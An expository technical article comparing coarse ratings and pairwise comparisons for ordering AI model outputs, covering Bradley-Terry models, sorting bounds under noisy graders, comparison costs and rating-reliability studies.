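# Coarse ratings versus pairwise comparisons for ordering model outputs

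## Ordering outputs by asking graders

Ordering model outputs means ranking several answers, texts or images from an AI model from best to worst. Some outputs, such as programs with tests, can be checked automatically. For others, such as essays or travel plans, developers rely on a grader, which may be a person or another AI model. The grader can make a pairwise comparison, choosing the better of two outputs, or give a coarse rating, scoring one output by itself on a scale with few levels, such as 1 to 5. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), named after the standard method of training models on human judgments, describes this choice as the largest decision in collecting such data. Most developers train on comparisons.

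### What the order is for

The simplest use is best-of-n selection. A model writes n answers to one prompt, a grader picks the best, and the user sees only that one. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measured the benefit with two AI graders, which scored every answer and kept the highest-scoring one. The gain over a single answer averaged 7.8 points with four answers and 17.2 points with forty. The average quality of the answers hardly changed as n grew, so the gain came from selecting among them.

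Best-of-n only requires a grader to identify the best answer to each prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, gives the example of four answers with qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A grader that picks the 0.90 answer succeeds even if it misorders the other three, while a random pick averages about 0.74. The scores also don't need to be comparable across prompts. In Landesberg's main data, 5,000 prompts with four answers each, an AI grader's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average. Much of the apparent agreement was about which prompts had good answers in general, which doesn't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt.

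Some training methods need the full order. In reinforcement learning on open-ended tasks, the model produces a group of outputs for one prompt, and training pushes it towards the better ones and away from the worse ones, so each output's rank matters. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ranks each group and derives the training signal from the ranks.

A reward model predicts human judgments and stands in for graders during training. It learns from an ordering of outputs but can also score outputs that weren't in it. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, point out that developers often have only N/2 comparisons for N outputs, so each output appears once and the model must work out its score from the text. They argue that the scores need only put outputs in the right order, because rescaling them without changing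 that order doesn't change which output is chosen. That is true when the trainer uses scores to pick among samples, but a training method that uses the size of each score also depends on the gaps between scores.

Selecting training data often requires scores that are comparable across prompts, because the selector keeps whatever clears a threshold. *AIR* (2025) compared sets of training pairs with similar gaps between the better and the worse output. Pairs whose better output scored 8 or more produced a model 9.35 points stronger overall than pairs whose better output scored 6 or less. Filtering by that score only makes sense if an 8 means the same thing on every prompt. *DataMan* (2025) makes a related case for rating the documents used in a model's initial training, because the selector needs to find acceptable documents, and a document doesn't have to be better than another to be acceptable.

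Comparisons made only within single prompts cannot put outputs from different prompts on a common scale. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves the standard model's predicted comparisons unchanged. Comparing across items avoids this problem. For *Edu-QuRating* (2026), Garrod, Ince and colleagues sampled 200,000 educational web documents, had an AI grader compare pairs of excerpts, and trained a smaller model on those comparisons to score each text individually. Their best version agreed with 91.7% of comparisons held out from training, and they used the method to score 322 million documents.

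### The two questions

Take the prompt "Why are there seasons?" and two short answers:

- Answer A: "Because the Earth's axis is tilted."
- Answer B: "Because the Earth's axis is tilted, each half of the planet gets more direct sunlight for part of the year."

For a coarse rating, the grader sees A alone and rates it from 1 (incorrect or unhelpful) to 5 (correct, clear and notably helpful), then does the same for B. Both answers are correct, clear and useful, which is the usual description of a 4, so a reasonable grader could give both a 4. For a pairwise comparison, the grader sees A and B together and says which is better. Most graders would pick B because it explains what the tilt does, a difference that two ratings of 4 would not show.

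Sorting the scores is enough to order rated outputs, but pairwise verdicts have to be combined into an order. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) mentions voting and tournaments as ways to do this. A comparison recorded on a numeric scale is still a comparison. Many developers use a five-point scale running from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, and some use eight points so that no tie is possible. Trainers commonly reduce these answers to a plain win or loss.

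### Latent quality, noise and ties

Statisticians describe both questions by assuming that each output has a latent quality, a number that nobody observes and that judgments reflect with error. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) analyses models in which a rating equals the latent quality plus a random error, and a comparison depends on the difference between two latent qualities, again with random error. If the rating scale is coarse, the grader must also round to one of its few levels.

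That random error, called noise, varies from one judgment to the next, so the same grader may answer differently when asked again. When Zhang and colleagues had an AI grader score the same outputs repeatedly, the scatter in the repeated scores was about as large as the differences between outputs.

Miscalibration is a systematic difference in how a grader maps quality onto the scale. A lenient grader consistently gives a 4 where colleagues give a 3, so asking the same grader again doesn't help. If one lenient grader rates all the outputs, their order is mostly preserved, but if that grader rates only half of them, that half ranks too high.

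Two outputs tie when they receive the same score or a grader calls them equal, which leaves their order undecided. Sometimes a tie is correct. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) found that expert raters gave equal scores to 53% of the pairs of English-to-German translations in their study, mostly because neither translation had any errors. A coarse scale also ties outputs that the grader could have told apart, as with the two answers about seasons, and best-of-n selection may then have to choose between them at random.

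### Thurstone and Bradley-Terry

Write q(A) and q(B) for the latent qualities of two outputs, and σ for the amount of noise in a comparison. The model that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published in 1927 gives the error a normal distribution:

P(A beats B) = Φ((q(A) − q(B)) / σ)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If A is better than B by σ, A wins with probability Φ(1), or about 0.84.

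Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry's model of 1952 uses a logistic error instead:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(q(A) − q(B)) / σ))

The same gap of one σ now gives about 0.73 because the logistic curve is wider for the same σ, not because the second model assumes worse graders. After rescaling by about 1.7, the two curves never differ by more than 0.01. Reward models mostly use Bradley-Terry.

In both models, two outputs of equal quality each win half the time, and close pairs are the hardest to judge. Only differences in quality matter, so the data cannot determine the zero point of the scale. Shah and colleagues also have to assume that a chain of comparisons connects every output to every other, because otherwise the data cannot place separate clusters of outputs relative to each other. If answers are never compared across prompts, the answers to different prompts form separate clusters.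 Neither formula has a term for position bias, a grader's tendency to favour an output because it is shown first or second. Zhang and colleagues address this by having every comparison made twice with the outputs swapped, which doubles the number of judgments.

### Measuring agreement between two orders

Kendall's tau measures how well two orders agree. It goes through every pair of outputs and counts the concordant pairs, C, which both orders place the same way, and the discordant pairs, D, which they place opposite ways. A pair that either order leaves tied counts as neither. The two common variants are:

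τ-a = (C − D) / (number of pairs)

τ-b = (C − D) / √((pairs not tied in the first order) × (pairs not tied in the second))

Suppose the true order of three outputs is X, Y, Z, and a grader rates them 5, 4 and 4. The pairs XY and XZ are concordant and YZ is tied, so C = 2 and D = 0. This gives a τ-a of 2/3, or 0.67, and a τ-b of 2/√(3 × 2), or 0.82. Breaking the tie at random would give a tau of 1 half the time and 1/3 the other half, which averages to 0.67. So τ-a equals the average score from breaking ties at random, while τ-b penalizes ties less.

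The choice between τ-a and τ-b can change which grader looks better. Deutsch and colleagues construct six translations, four of which human raters consider equal. One automatic scorer reproduces the four-way tie but swaps the remaining two. Another orders those two correctly but gives different scores to the four tied translations. The second scorer has the higher τ-a, 0.60 to 0.47, but the first has a slightly higher τ-b, 0.78 to 0.77. τ-b also has a more serious problem. If a grader gives every output for a prompt the same score, the formula divides by zero, and in practice analysts drop that prompt from the average. A grader can therefore raise its average by giving all outputs the same score on hard prompts.

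### Four ways to count the cost

The difference in workload between rating and comparing outputs depends on whether one counts judgments, outputs read, grader time or, for an AI grader, tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes and that its provider usually bills for). Rating four answers takes four judgments, while comparing every pair takes six, or 1.5 times as many. But each comparison involves reading two answers, so the grader reads twelve answers instead of four, or three times as many. When Landesberg ran both procedures on 100 prompts with the small model GPT-4.1-mini, the ratings used 199,087 tokens and the comparisons 478,549, or 2.4 times as many. This ratio presumably falls between 1.5 and 3 because every call also includes the prompt and the instructions, however many answers it contains.

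Time is harder to predict. A person who remembers an answer need not reread it in full for the next comparison, but an AI grader normally processes it again. An AI grader can also handle many judgments at once, so making fewer calls may not shorten the wait proportionally. In one training run, *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) replaced the comparison of all pairs with a tournament, which cut the grader calls per prompt from 28 to 21. Total training time fell almost in proportion, from 88.59 hours to 67.77.

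The number of judgments depends on what counts as one. *DataMan* counts N(N − 1) comparisons for N documents, which includes each pair in both orders, and then multiplies by 40 because the procedure it criticises uses 40 predictions per comparison. Garrod and colleagues avoided repeated questions by reading the probabilities that the grader assigned to "A" and "B" in a single call. This took a twentieth as many calls and gave nearly the same numbers.

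### Sixty-four answers to one prompt

Suppose a model has written 64 answers to a single prompt, each about 300 words (400 tokens) long, and no two are equally good. The prompt and grading instructions add 200 tokens per call, and the rating scale has five levels. The goal is either to rank all the answers or just to find the best one. The table shows how much work it takes to rate every answer once and to run a round robin, which compares every answer with every other one. It assumes that people read 250 words a minute and reread an answer each time they judge it.

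| | Rate each answer once | Compare every pair once |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 64 | 2,016 |
| Outputs read | 64 | 4,032 |
| Reading time for people | 77 minutes | 81 hours |
| Tokens read by an AI grader | 38,400 | 2,016,000 |

The round robin takes 32 to 63 times as much grading as the ratings, depending on the row, but sorting methods need far fewer comparisons. Ratings with five levels cannot fully order the 64 answers, because at least 13 must share a score.

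There are three positions on what kind of judgments to ask graders for. Supporters of using only comparisons, including Zhang and colleagues, hold that scores for single outputs are too noisy and too bunched together to trust. They work in the comparison-only model, where the order can be learned only through pairwise comparisons. Supporters of using only ratings hold that one judgment per output is good enough and that comparisons don't add enough to justify the extra work. *DataMan* takes this approach to selecting training text. Supporters of combining the two hold that the grader should first rate the outputs, which sorts them into rough groups with little work, and then compare only those whose order is still in doubt.

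## Comparisons only: how they build an order and what they cost

### Why a grader may prefer to compare

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training models on human feedback, argued for comparisons because he often had no absolute sense of how good a single action of an AI system was when he imagined rating it between 0 and 1. His judgment depended on what the system was capable of and what else it could have done. For example, a summary that misses one point is good for a weak model but poor for a strong one, so a grader who sees only that summary has to guess at the standard. With a second summary, the grader can judge the first against it.

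Smith (2016), in *Monte Carlo Sort for unreliable human comparisons*, makes the same criticism of surveys that ask people to rate their enjoyment of various activities from 1 to 10. Nobody has such a scale in mind, but most people can say whether they prefer golf or tennis.

In *Efficient feedback*, an essay on Arbital, a website that explained topics in mathematics and AI, Christiano points out that graders may also want to become stricter as the system improves. Ratings then need constant readjustment, because a 4 from the first week of training no longer means the same as a 4 from the tenth. A judgment that B is better than A doesn't need to be readjusted. Ratings are also least useful at the start of training, when nearly every output is bad and deserves the lowest score.

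Even with a fixed standard, scores have to be sensitive and consistent. If a small improvement doesn't raise the score, training doesn't reward it. The two answers about the seasons both earned a 4, so a model that learned to write the better one would gain nothing. If the grader scores the same quality differently from one hour to the next, the variation hides small improvements. A scale from 1 to 100 would help only if the grader could reliably tell an 81 from an 84 over hundreds of separate judgments. A side-by-side comparison only requires the grader to notice the difference, and in crowd experiments Shah and colleagues found comparisons less noisy than ratings.

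Christiano makes one exception, for a grader with unlimited time, who could list the alternatives, work out what the system is capable of and score each action accordingly. He thinks no real grader has that much time. His case for comparisons is therefore about what graders can manage in practice, and he bases it on introspection rather than measurement.

### Preferences that go in circles

Training on comparisons doesn't require scores. The trainer draws two outputs from the current model, the grader picks the better one, and the trainer adjusts the model towards it. Because both outputs come from the current model, the standard for winning rises automatically as the model improves.

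If the grader's preferences are consistent, this process pushes the model towards the best output. But a grader might prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. This could happen if X is the most accurate answer, Y the clearest and Z the most complete, and the grader judges each pair by the quality that differs most between the two. No order of the three answers agrees with all three preferences. A sorting method would still return an order, but that order would depend on which pairs it happened to compare.

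Christiano handles such cycles by treating the comparison as a zero-sum game. Two players each submit an output, and C(a, b) is the amount a wins from b, so C(a, b) = −C(b, a). A minimax equilibrium of this game is a way of choosing outputs, possibly at random, that no opponent can beat on average. If the grader's preferences come from a score V, so that C(a, b) = V(a) − V(b), the equilibrium is to submit the output with the highest score. In the cycle of X, Y and Z, with every win worth 1, the equilibrium is to submit each answer a third of the time.

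The shares change if the grader also reports how strong each preference is. If X beats Y by 0.6, while Y beats Z and Z beats X by only 0.2 each, the equilibrium is 20% X, 20% Y and 60% Z. Z has the largest share because it beats X, which would otherwise be favored for its large win over Y.

This solution does not produce an order. Users who ask the same question would get X, Y or Z by chance, and a training method that needs each output's rank would not have one. The solution also guarantees only that, for any output x in the mixture and any alternative y, x does better than y against some plausible third output, but y may still beat x directly. A grader who reports only winners also discards the strength of each preference, so a narrow win counts as much as a decisive one. Training reaches the equilibrium only if it converges, which Christiano states as a condition.

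He considers the result good enough for most of the uses he has in mind. How much the cycles matter depends on where they occur. In *Are Optimal Algorithms Still Optimal?*, Wisznia, Bolaños and colleagues (2025) use language models to rank search results and warn of inconsistent verdicts on documents that are nearly equivalent or whose value depends on context. A cycle among nearly equal items does little harm, since any order of them is close to right. A cycle like the one among X, Y and Z is more serious, because the grader has several standards and no fixed way to weigh them.

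### The fewest comparisons that can settle an order

Suppose a true order exists and the grader never makes a mistake. The n outputs have n! possible orders, where n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. Each comparison has two possible answers, so c comparisons can produce at most 2^c sequences of answers. If 2^c is smaller than n!, at least two orders would produce identical answers, so the method could not tell them apart. A method that always finds the order therefore needs at least log2(n!) comparisons in the worst case.

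For the 64 answers in the earlier example, log2(64!) is just under 296. A round robin uses 2,016 comparisons, nearly seven times as many, because most of their results follow from earlier ones. For example, if an error-free grader prefers A to B and B to C, comparing A with C adds no information.

Merge sort avoids most of the redundant comparisons. It first compares outputs in pairs to make sorted lists of two, then keeps merging two lists into one. To merge two lists, the grader repeatedly compares the best remaining output of each and adds the winner to the end of the merged list, until one list is empty.

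Suppose four outputs have the true order A, B, C, D, and the first two comparisons produce the lists B, D and A, C. When the lists are merged, A beats B, then B beats C, then C beats D. Only D is left, so it goes last without another comparison. That makes five comparisons out of six possible pairs, and five is the minimum, since log2(4!) is about 4.6. The grader never compared A with D, because A beat B and B had already beaten D.

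With 64 outputs, merge sort needs at most 321 comparisons, and about 305 on average if the outputs start in random order. A more elaborate method from 1959, merge-insertion sort, needs at most 303. These methods come within a few percent of the theoretical minimum, so a better one can't save many comparisons unless the grader starts with some idea of the order.

On the earlier assumptions about length and reading speed, merge sort takes a person up to 13 hours and an AI grader up to 321,000 tokens, eight to ten times as much as rating every answer once. Finding only the best answer takes just 63 comparisons, because each comparison in a knockout tournament eliminates one answer. That is about two and a half hours of reading, or 63,000 tokens, less than twice as much as the ratings. The extra reading is therefore a weak objection to using comparisons for best-of-n selection with a reliable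 grader.

### Errors that repetition removes

Real graders make mistakes. Suppose each answer is wrong 20% of the time, independently of every other answer, even when the grader sees the same pair again. A single merge sort of 64 outputs would then contain about 64 wrong verdicts. Asking five times and taking the majority cuts the error rate to 5.8%, which is the chance that at least three answers out of five are wrong:

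10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

That raises the total to about 1,600 comparisons and still leaves around 19 wrong verdicts. The grader would have to judge each pair 17 times, or nearly 5,500 comparisons in total, to bring the expected number of wrong verdicts below one.

Repeating every comparison a fixed number of times wastes answers on pairs that are already clear. In *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, Gu and Xu (2023) update the probability that A is better after each answer and stop once that probability is high or low enough. If 20% of answers are wrong, each answer in A's favour multiplies the odds that A is better by four, so a lead of four answers makes the odds 256 to 1. Stopping at that lead takes 6.6 answers on average and leaves an error rate of about 0.4%. A fixed majority vote needs 15 answers for the same reliability.

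Their main result is the minimum cost of sorting with such a grader. If each answer is wrong with probability p, the number of comparisons needed to find the whole order, with a chance of failure that vanishes as n grows, is approximately

(1 / I(p) + 1 / ((1 − 2p) × log2((1 − p) / p))) × n log2 n

Here I(p) = 1 + p log2 p + (1 − p) log2(1 − p) is the information in one noisy answer, in bits. The first term is the number of comparisons needed to collect enough information to identify the order. The second is the number needed to confirm that each output is better than the one just below it, which requires near-certainty about every pair of neighbours.

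| Error rate | Bits per answer | Comparisons, as a multiple of n log2 n |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 2.3 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 4.4 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 10.5 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 43 |

Gu and Xu proved that a method exists that achieves this number and that no method can do better. Before their paper, the best method with a known guarantee needed about 6.2 × n log2 n comparisons at a 10% error rate, while the proven minimum was 1.9 × n log2 n. For 64 outputs and 20% errors, the formula gives about 1,700 comparisons, over five times as many as an error-free merge sort needs. This is only a rough estimate, because the formula is exact only for very long lists (with no errors it gives 384 instead of 296). A grader who is wrong 40% of the time would need ten times as many comparisons as one who is wrong 20% of the time.

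### Errors that recur

All of this assumes that a grader who gets a comparison wrong may get it right when asked again. But a language model run without randomness gives the same verdict every time it sees the same prompt. A person who misread a technical point once will probably misread it again, and a grader with a position bias will keep favoring the same output unless someone swaps the order.

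Braverman and Mossel (2007), in *Noisy sorting without resampling*, study the extreme case, where comparing the same pair again always repeats the first result. Each pair's result is right with a fixed probability above one half, and errors on different pairs are independent. Nobody can then recover the exact order of a long list, because the best evidence about two neighbours is their direct comparison, and if that is wrong there is no way to find out.

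The method instead looks for the order that contradicts the fewest verdicts. For n outputs, with high probability, each one in that order is within a constant multiple of log n places of its true position. The displacements add up to at most a constant multiple of n, so the average output is off by a bounded number of places, however long the list. The method needs only on the order of n log n comparisons, so recurring errors reduce accuracy but don't make the number of comparisons grow any faster.

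The original method was impractical, though. Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults*, traced the constants through the proof and found that, at a 20% error rate, the bound on its computing time is n to the power of about 850,000. Their own method takes time proportional to n log n. It sorts a small sample, inserts the other outputs in batches that double the length of the list, and rearranges outputs locally after each batch to undo the disorder caused by the insertions. They also prove that no method can improve on displacements of this size by more than a constant factor.

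Their guarantee requires an error rate below 25% if the rate is the same for every pair. If the rate varies and has no known minimum, the limit is one in eleven, or about 9%. Graders choosing between outputs of similar quality will often exceed both limits. These mistakes do less damage, however, because swapping two nearly equal outputs changes little.

Independence between pairs is a bigger assumption. A grader who favours long answers will prefer a padded answer to each of its neighbours, so the errors all favour the padded answer, and the other comparisons reinforce the mistake instead of correcting it. No way of combining verdicts can fix this, and a rating by the same grader would probably have the same bias.

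### Counting wins

A simpler way to build an order is to compare every pair of outputs and rank them by number of wins. *Precise Zero-Shot Pointwise Ranking with LLMs through Post-Aggregated Global Context Information* (2025) describes this as an established way to rank search results with language models, alongside sorting methods that use fewer model calls.

The main advantage of counting wins is that it assumes little about the verdicts. Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, define an output's score as its chance of beating a randomly chosen output. Counting wins estimates that score directly, even if the verdicts don't follow Bradley-Terry or form cycles in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A. They prove that win counts identify the k highest-scoring outputs with close to the fewest comparisons possible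 for any method that doesn't use earlier results to choose its pairs.

The result describes how the number of comparisons needed grows, but its constants are too loose for small groups. For 64 outputs in a single round robin, the guarantee requires the scores on either side of the cutoff to differ by more than 2, which is impossible because the scores are probabilities and can't differ by more than 1.

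Win counts perform worst when every pair has the same error rate. In a round robin of 64 outputs with 20% errors, neighbours in the true order differ by only 0.6 expected wins, while random error typically shifts each total by about 3. The better of two neighbours therefore finishes ahead only about 55% of the time, counting a tie as half, compared with about 91% for outputs ten places apart. Braverman and Mossel (2009) note in *Sorting from Noisy Information* that, under these conditions, the chance that the best of n outputs also has the most wins shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Counting wins takes on the order of n³ log n comparisons to recover the exact order, according to Shah and Wainwright, while adaptive sorting takes on the order of n log n if repeated comparisons err independently.

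When every pair of outputs is compared equally often, ranking the outputs by wins gives the same order as fitting a Bradley-Terry model, because the fitted qualities make each output's expected number of wins equal its actual number. If some outputs have faced harder opponents than others, raw win counts are unfair and the full model is the better choice.

### Sorting when close pairs are the hard ones

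Sorting methods infer most of the order from a few comparisons, so one wrong answer can misplace many outputs. Maystre and Grossglauser (2017) show in *Just Sort It! A Simple and Effective Approach to Active Preference Learning* that these errors do less damage than one might expect when they follow the Bradley-Terry model.

Quicksort picks one output at random as a pivot, compares all the others with it, and splits them into a better group and a worse group. It repeats this within each group until every group has at most one output. The total displacement, which is the sum of how far each output ends up from its true rank, is provably at most twice the sum of the rank distances between the two outputs in each wrong verdict. A mistake about outputs three places apart therefore adds at most six places. A mistake about the best and worst of 64 could add up to 126, but under the Bradley-Terry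 model such a mistake is extremely unlikely if the outputs are spread out in quality.

If the gaps in quality between neighbouring outputs are random but equal on average, the total displacement after one Quicksort (the sum of how many places each output is from its correct position) grows only in proportion to the number of outputs. No method that compares each pair at most once can do better, apart from a constant factor. So a few hundred well-chosen comparisons put a long list roughly in order, even when many comparisons between neighbours are little better than chance. Accuracy falls as the outputs get closer in quality. In simulations, packing them twice as closely roughly doubled the total displacement.

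For larger budgets, they recommend sorting the same outputs repeatedly until the budget runs out. The analyst then discards the sorted lists and fits a Bradley-Terry model to all the individual comparisons. Because sorting is used only to choose informative pairs, a mistake in one run can't permanently determine an output's position.

They tested the approach on rankings of 100 kinds of sushi by 5,000 people, split into 225,000 comparisons. When a method selected a pair, they drew one of the real comparisons of that pair at random, so the errors did not have to follow the Bradley-Terry model. After one complete sort, which took slightly under 1,000 comparisons, repeated sorting performed as well as methods that calculate the most informative pair at every step. Those methods took several hours to select 10,000 pairs, while sorting took a fraction of a second.

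Repeated merge sort needed about half as many comparisons as random pairs to reach the same accuracy when ranking 6,120 animated images by how well they expressed happiness. That test is less independent, because the verdicts came from a Bradley-Terry model fitted to real votes. Always picking the most uncertain pair did badly in the long run on the sushi data, because it kept returning to a few pairs whose items were almost impossible to tell apart.

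### Starting from a guess

The limit of log2(n!) assumes that every order is equally likely at the start. Peters and Procaccia, in *Preference Elicitation as Average-Case Sorting*, use a method that does better when there is earlier evidence about the order. It inserts outputs into a sorted list one at a time. For each new output, it calculates the probability of every possible position and picks the comparison that splits the probability as evenly as possible. If the new output almost certainly belongs near the top, the method first compares it with an output near the top instead of one in the middle.

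For m outputs, the expected number of comparisons is at most H + 2(m − 1), where H is the entropy of the prior, or the number of bits still needed to determine the order given the earlier evidence. With no evidence, H is log2(m!). If the order is probably close to a reference order, and each pair on which they disagree makes an order half as likely, H is at most 2 bits per output. For 64 outputs, this limits H to 128 bits instead of 296, so the expected number of comparisons is at most 254. But a reference order this accurate already ranks about 97% of the pairs correctly.

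Priors learned from real rankings save fewer comparisons. Peters and Procaccia simulated people ranking the same items one after another and used the earlier rankings to predict the next one. This saved 10.1% of comparisons on average across their datasets. For ten kinds of sushi, the average fell from 23.41 comparisons to 20.96, which is below the minimum average of 21.8 without a prior. For one set of votes on six candidates, it fell by 28%, from 10.69 to 7.71.

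The method saves questions overall, but people with unusual preferences have to answer more than average. Peters and Procaccia also worry that respondents might notice which answer the system expects and go along with it. Their simulations assume every answer is correct, so they don't show how well the method recovers when a confident guess is wrong and the grader is also noisy. For model outputs, the guess could come from a reward model or a quick round of ratings.

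### The price of waiting

Every method that reduces the number of comparisons uses earlier answers to choose later pairs, so the grader can't do all the work at once. The methods that need the fewest comparisons also require the most waiting between them. *Fullrank* (Smith and Niederman, 2025), a program for ranking lists by hand, picks the most informative pair after every answer. That suits one person at a keyboard, but it would leave nearly all of a thousand crowd workers idle.

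The table shows the trade-off for 64 outputs, assuming that graders judge every comparison correctly and that there are enough of them to make any number of comparisons at once. A round is a batch of comparisons that don't depend on one another.

| Method | Comparisons | Rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin | 2,016 | 1 | full order |
| Seven random pivots, then all pairs within each group | about 775 | 2 | full order |
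| Quicksort | about 360 | about 10 | full order |
| Merge sort | at most 321 | up to 120 | full order |
| Knockout | 63 | 6 | best output only |

Merge sort is slow because each merge makes its comparisons one at a time, and the last merge alone can take 63 steps. Sorting in a single round instead requires comparing essentially every pair, because only a direct comparison can separate two neighbours, and nobody knows in advance which outputs are neighbours. Braverman, Mao and Peres (2019), in *Sorted Top-k in Rounds*, prove that the number of comparisons grows as n² with one round but only n^1.5 with two, and that a fixed error rate multiplies both by log n.

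A round of comparisons can be slow when people do the judging. Braverman, Mao and Weinberg (2016), in *Parallel Algorithms for Select and Partition with Noisy Comparisons*, give the example of students grading each other's work, where a round might take a week. At that pace, merge sort on 64 essays could take over two years. The paper shows that separating the better half from the worse half takes only four rounds, even with errors, using on the order of n log n comparisons. A developer who only wants to discard the weaker outputs can therefore avoid the long wait for a full order.

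AI graders answer in seconds, but delays still matter when a training run depends on the result. Wisznia and colleagues ranked 100 documents per search query with two sorting methods. Heapsort used fewer comparisons but had to make them one at a time. Quicksort compares many documents with the same pivot, so it could send those comparisons to the model together. With batches of two, it needed almost 45% fewer calls than Heapsort, and with batches of 128 it finished 5.5 times as fast with similar accuracy. Batching doesn't reduce the number of comparisons, so it doesn't save money for a developer who pays by the token.

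The objection also weakens when there are many prompts, because the comparisons for one prompt don't depend on those for another. A developer with 1,000 prompts can send the first comparison for all of them at once, then the second, and so on. Ordering the outputs for each prompt still takes as many steps, but the grader is rarely idle.

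## Ratings only: one judgment per output

### What one rating is worth

No rating depends on another, so 64 graders could rate the 64 answers from the earlier example at the same time, and the developer would have every score after one round.

The number of ratings also grows only in proportion to the number of outputs. *Think Before You Score* (2026), which trains a reward model for generated images, gives this as a reason to use ratings in reinforcement learning, because it makes larger groups of outputs practical.

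A rating can also carry more information than a comparison. A rating on k levels carries up to log2(k) bits, or about 2.3 bits for five levels, while a comparison without ties carries at most one bit and requires reading two outputs. Per output read, a five-level rating can therefore carry up to 4.6 times as much information.

A rating reaches that maximum only if the grader makes no errors and uses all the levels equally often. If 60% of outputs get a 4, 20% a 3, 10% a 5, 8% a 2 and 2% a 1, a rating carries at most 1.6 bits.

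Every rating helps to order its output against all the others. Suppose an error-free grader spreads the 64 answers as evenly as possible over five levels. Those 64 ratings order 1,638 of the 2,016 pairs, or 81%. Sorting the answers into the same five groups using only comparisons would take at least 138 comparisons in the worst case. If the model then writes a 65th answer, one more rating puts it in its group. Inserting it into a fully sorted list takes up to seven comparisons, but also finds its exact position.

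### Why the sorting bound doesn't apply

Rating each of 64 answers once puts them mostly in order, although a full ordering by pairwise comparison takes at least 296 comparisons. That minimum assumes two possible outcomes per judgment, while n ratings on k levels can produce k^n different sequences of outcomes. A teacher who sorts exam papers into piles by grade never compares two papers, and programmers use the same method, called counting sort, on numbers with a small range. But the teacher needs a fixed standard for each grade, and Christiano doubted that graders of AI systems have one.

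Sixty-four ratings on five levels carry at most 149 bits of information, about half of the 296 needed to fully order 64 outputs. Two outputs on the same level stay tied, so k levels can fully order at most k outputs. In the example, 378 pairs remain tied however good the grader is. Averaging over several graders may separate some of these pairs, since five graders with five levels each can produce 21 different totals. It doesn't help if all the graders round the same way.

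### The translation experiment of 2018

The case for ratings also requires that people can rate about as reliably as they can compare. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with machine translations of TED talks from German into English. They chose 400 pairs of translations that were similar in length but different in quality. Sixteen raters scored the 800 translations one at a time, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Fourteen raters compared the translations in each pair, with "no preference" as an option. All were university students fluent in both languages, and none saw a reference translation. Raters judged a quarter of the material twice, to test whether they were consistent.

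The table shows how much the raters agreed, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| | 5-point ratings | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| After standardizing each rater's scores | 0.28 | not applicable |
| After also dropping inconsistent raters | 0.51 (8 of 16 left) | 0.39 (5 of 14 left) |
| After dropping disputed translations instead | 0.32 | 0.35 |

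The figures of 0.51 and 0.39 favor ratings, but they depend on the filtering. Kreutzer and colleagues dropped raters whose agreement with themselves fell below a cutoff of 0.49 for ratings and 0.66 for comparisons. Without filtering or standardizing, the two formats were equally reliable. When they kept all the raters and removed the most disputed translations, comparisons were slightly more reliable. The raters also found comparing a little easier, giving it 5.7 on a scale where 10 meant very easy, against 4.8 for rating.

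A later overview, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020), cites 0.51 and 0.39 as evidence that ratings are more reliable. It attributes the 0.39 to dropping disputed translations, although that filter produced 0.35. The original data support the weaker claim that ratings were about as reliable as comparisons, with the advantage that analysts could correct for each rater's habits.

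The 2018 experiment then trained one reward model on the ratings and another on the comparisons, and used each to improve a translation system that had not been trained on TED talks. The system's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with the ratings and to 27.8 with the comparisons.

Ratings did better than comparisons. The advantage seems to come from how the reward models learned from each format, and probably not from people rating more reliably than they compared. When Kreutzer and colleagues replaced the human judgments with simulated ones, calculated from reference translations, the results were almost the same, 28.2 and 27.8. Using only the eight most consistent raters didn't raise the score above 28.1.

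Ratings from less careful graders can be useless. Researchers had earlier tried to improve a translation system with 148,000 star ratings from users of an e-commerce site, but the attempt failed, and they blamed unreliable ratings.

### What later studies found

Later work doesn't settle which format people use more consistently. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), the same professional translators judged the same material in several ways. Choosing the better of two translations gave an alpha of 0.24 for both language pairs, barely above the 0.22 and 0.23 for marking errors in one translation at a time. Marking errors with both translations in view gave higher alphas, 0.25 and 0.36. The single-translation figures come from marking errors, not from a simple 1-to-5 rating, so this is only indirect evidence against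 ratings.

In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found the opposite for videos. Five graders reached an alpha of 0.49 when they marked single videos as pass or fail, and 0.35 when they compared two videos. Lian and colleagues chose two levels because they expected graders to disagree about the middle of a five-level scale. But a pass/fail label carries at most one bit, the same as a comparison, so using only two levels gives up much of the information advantage of ratings.

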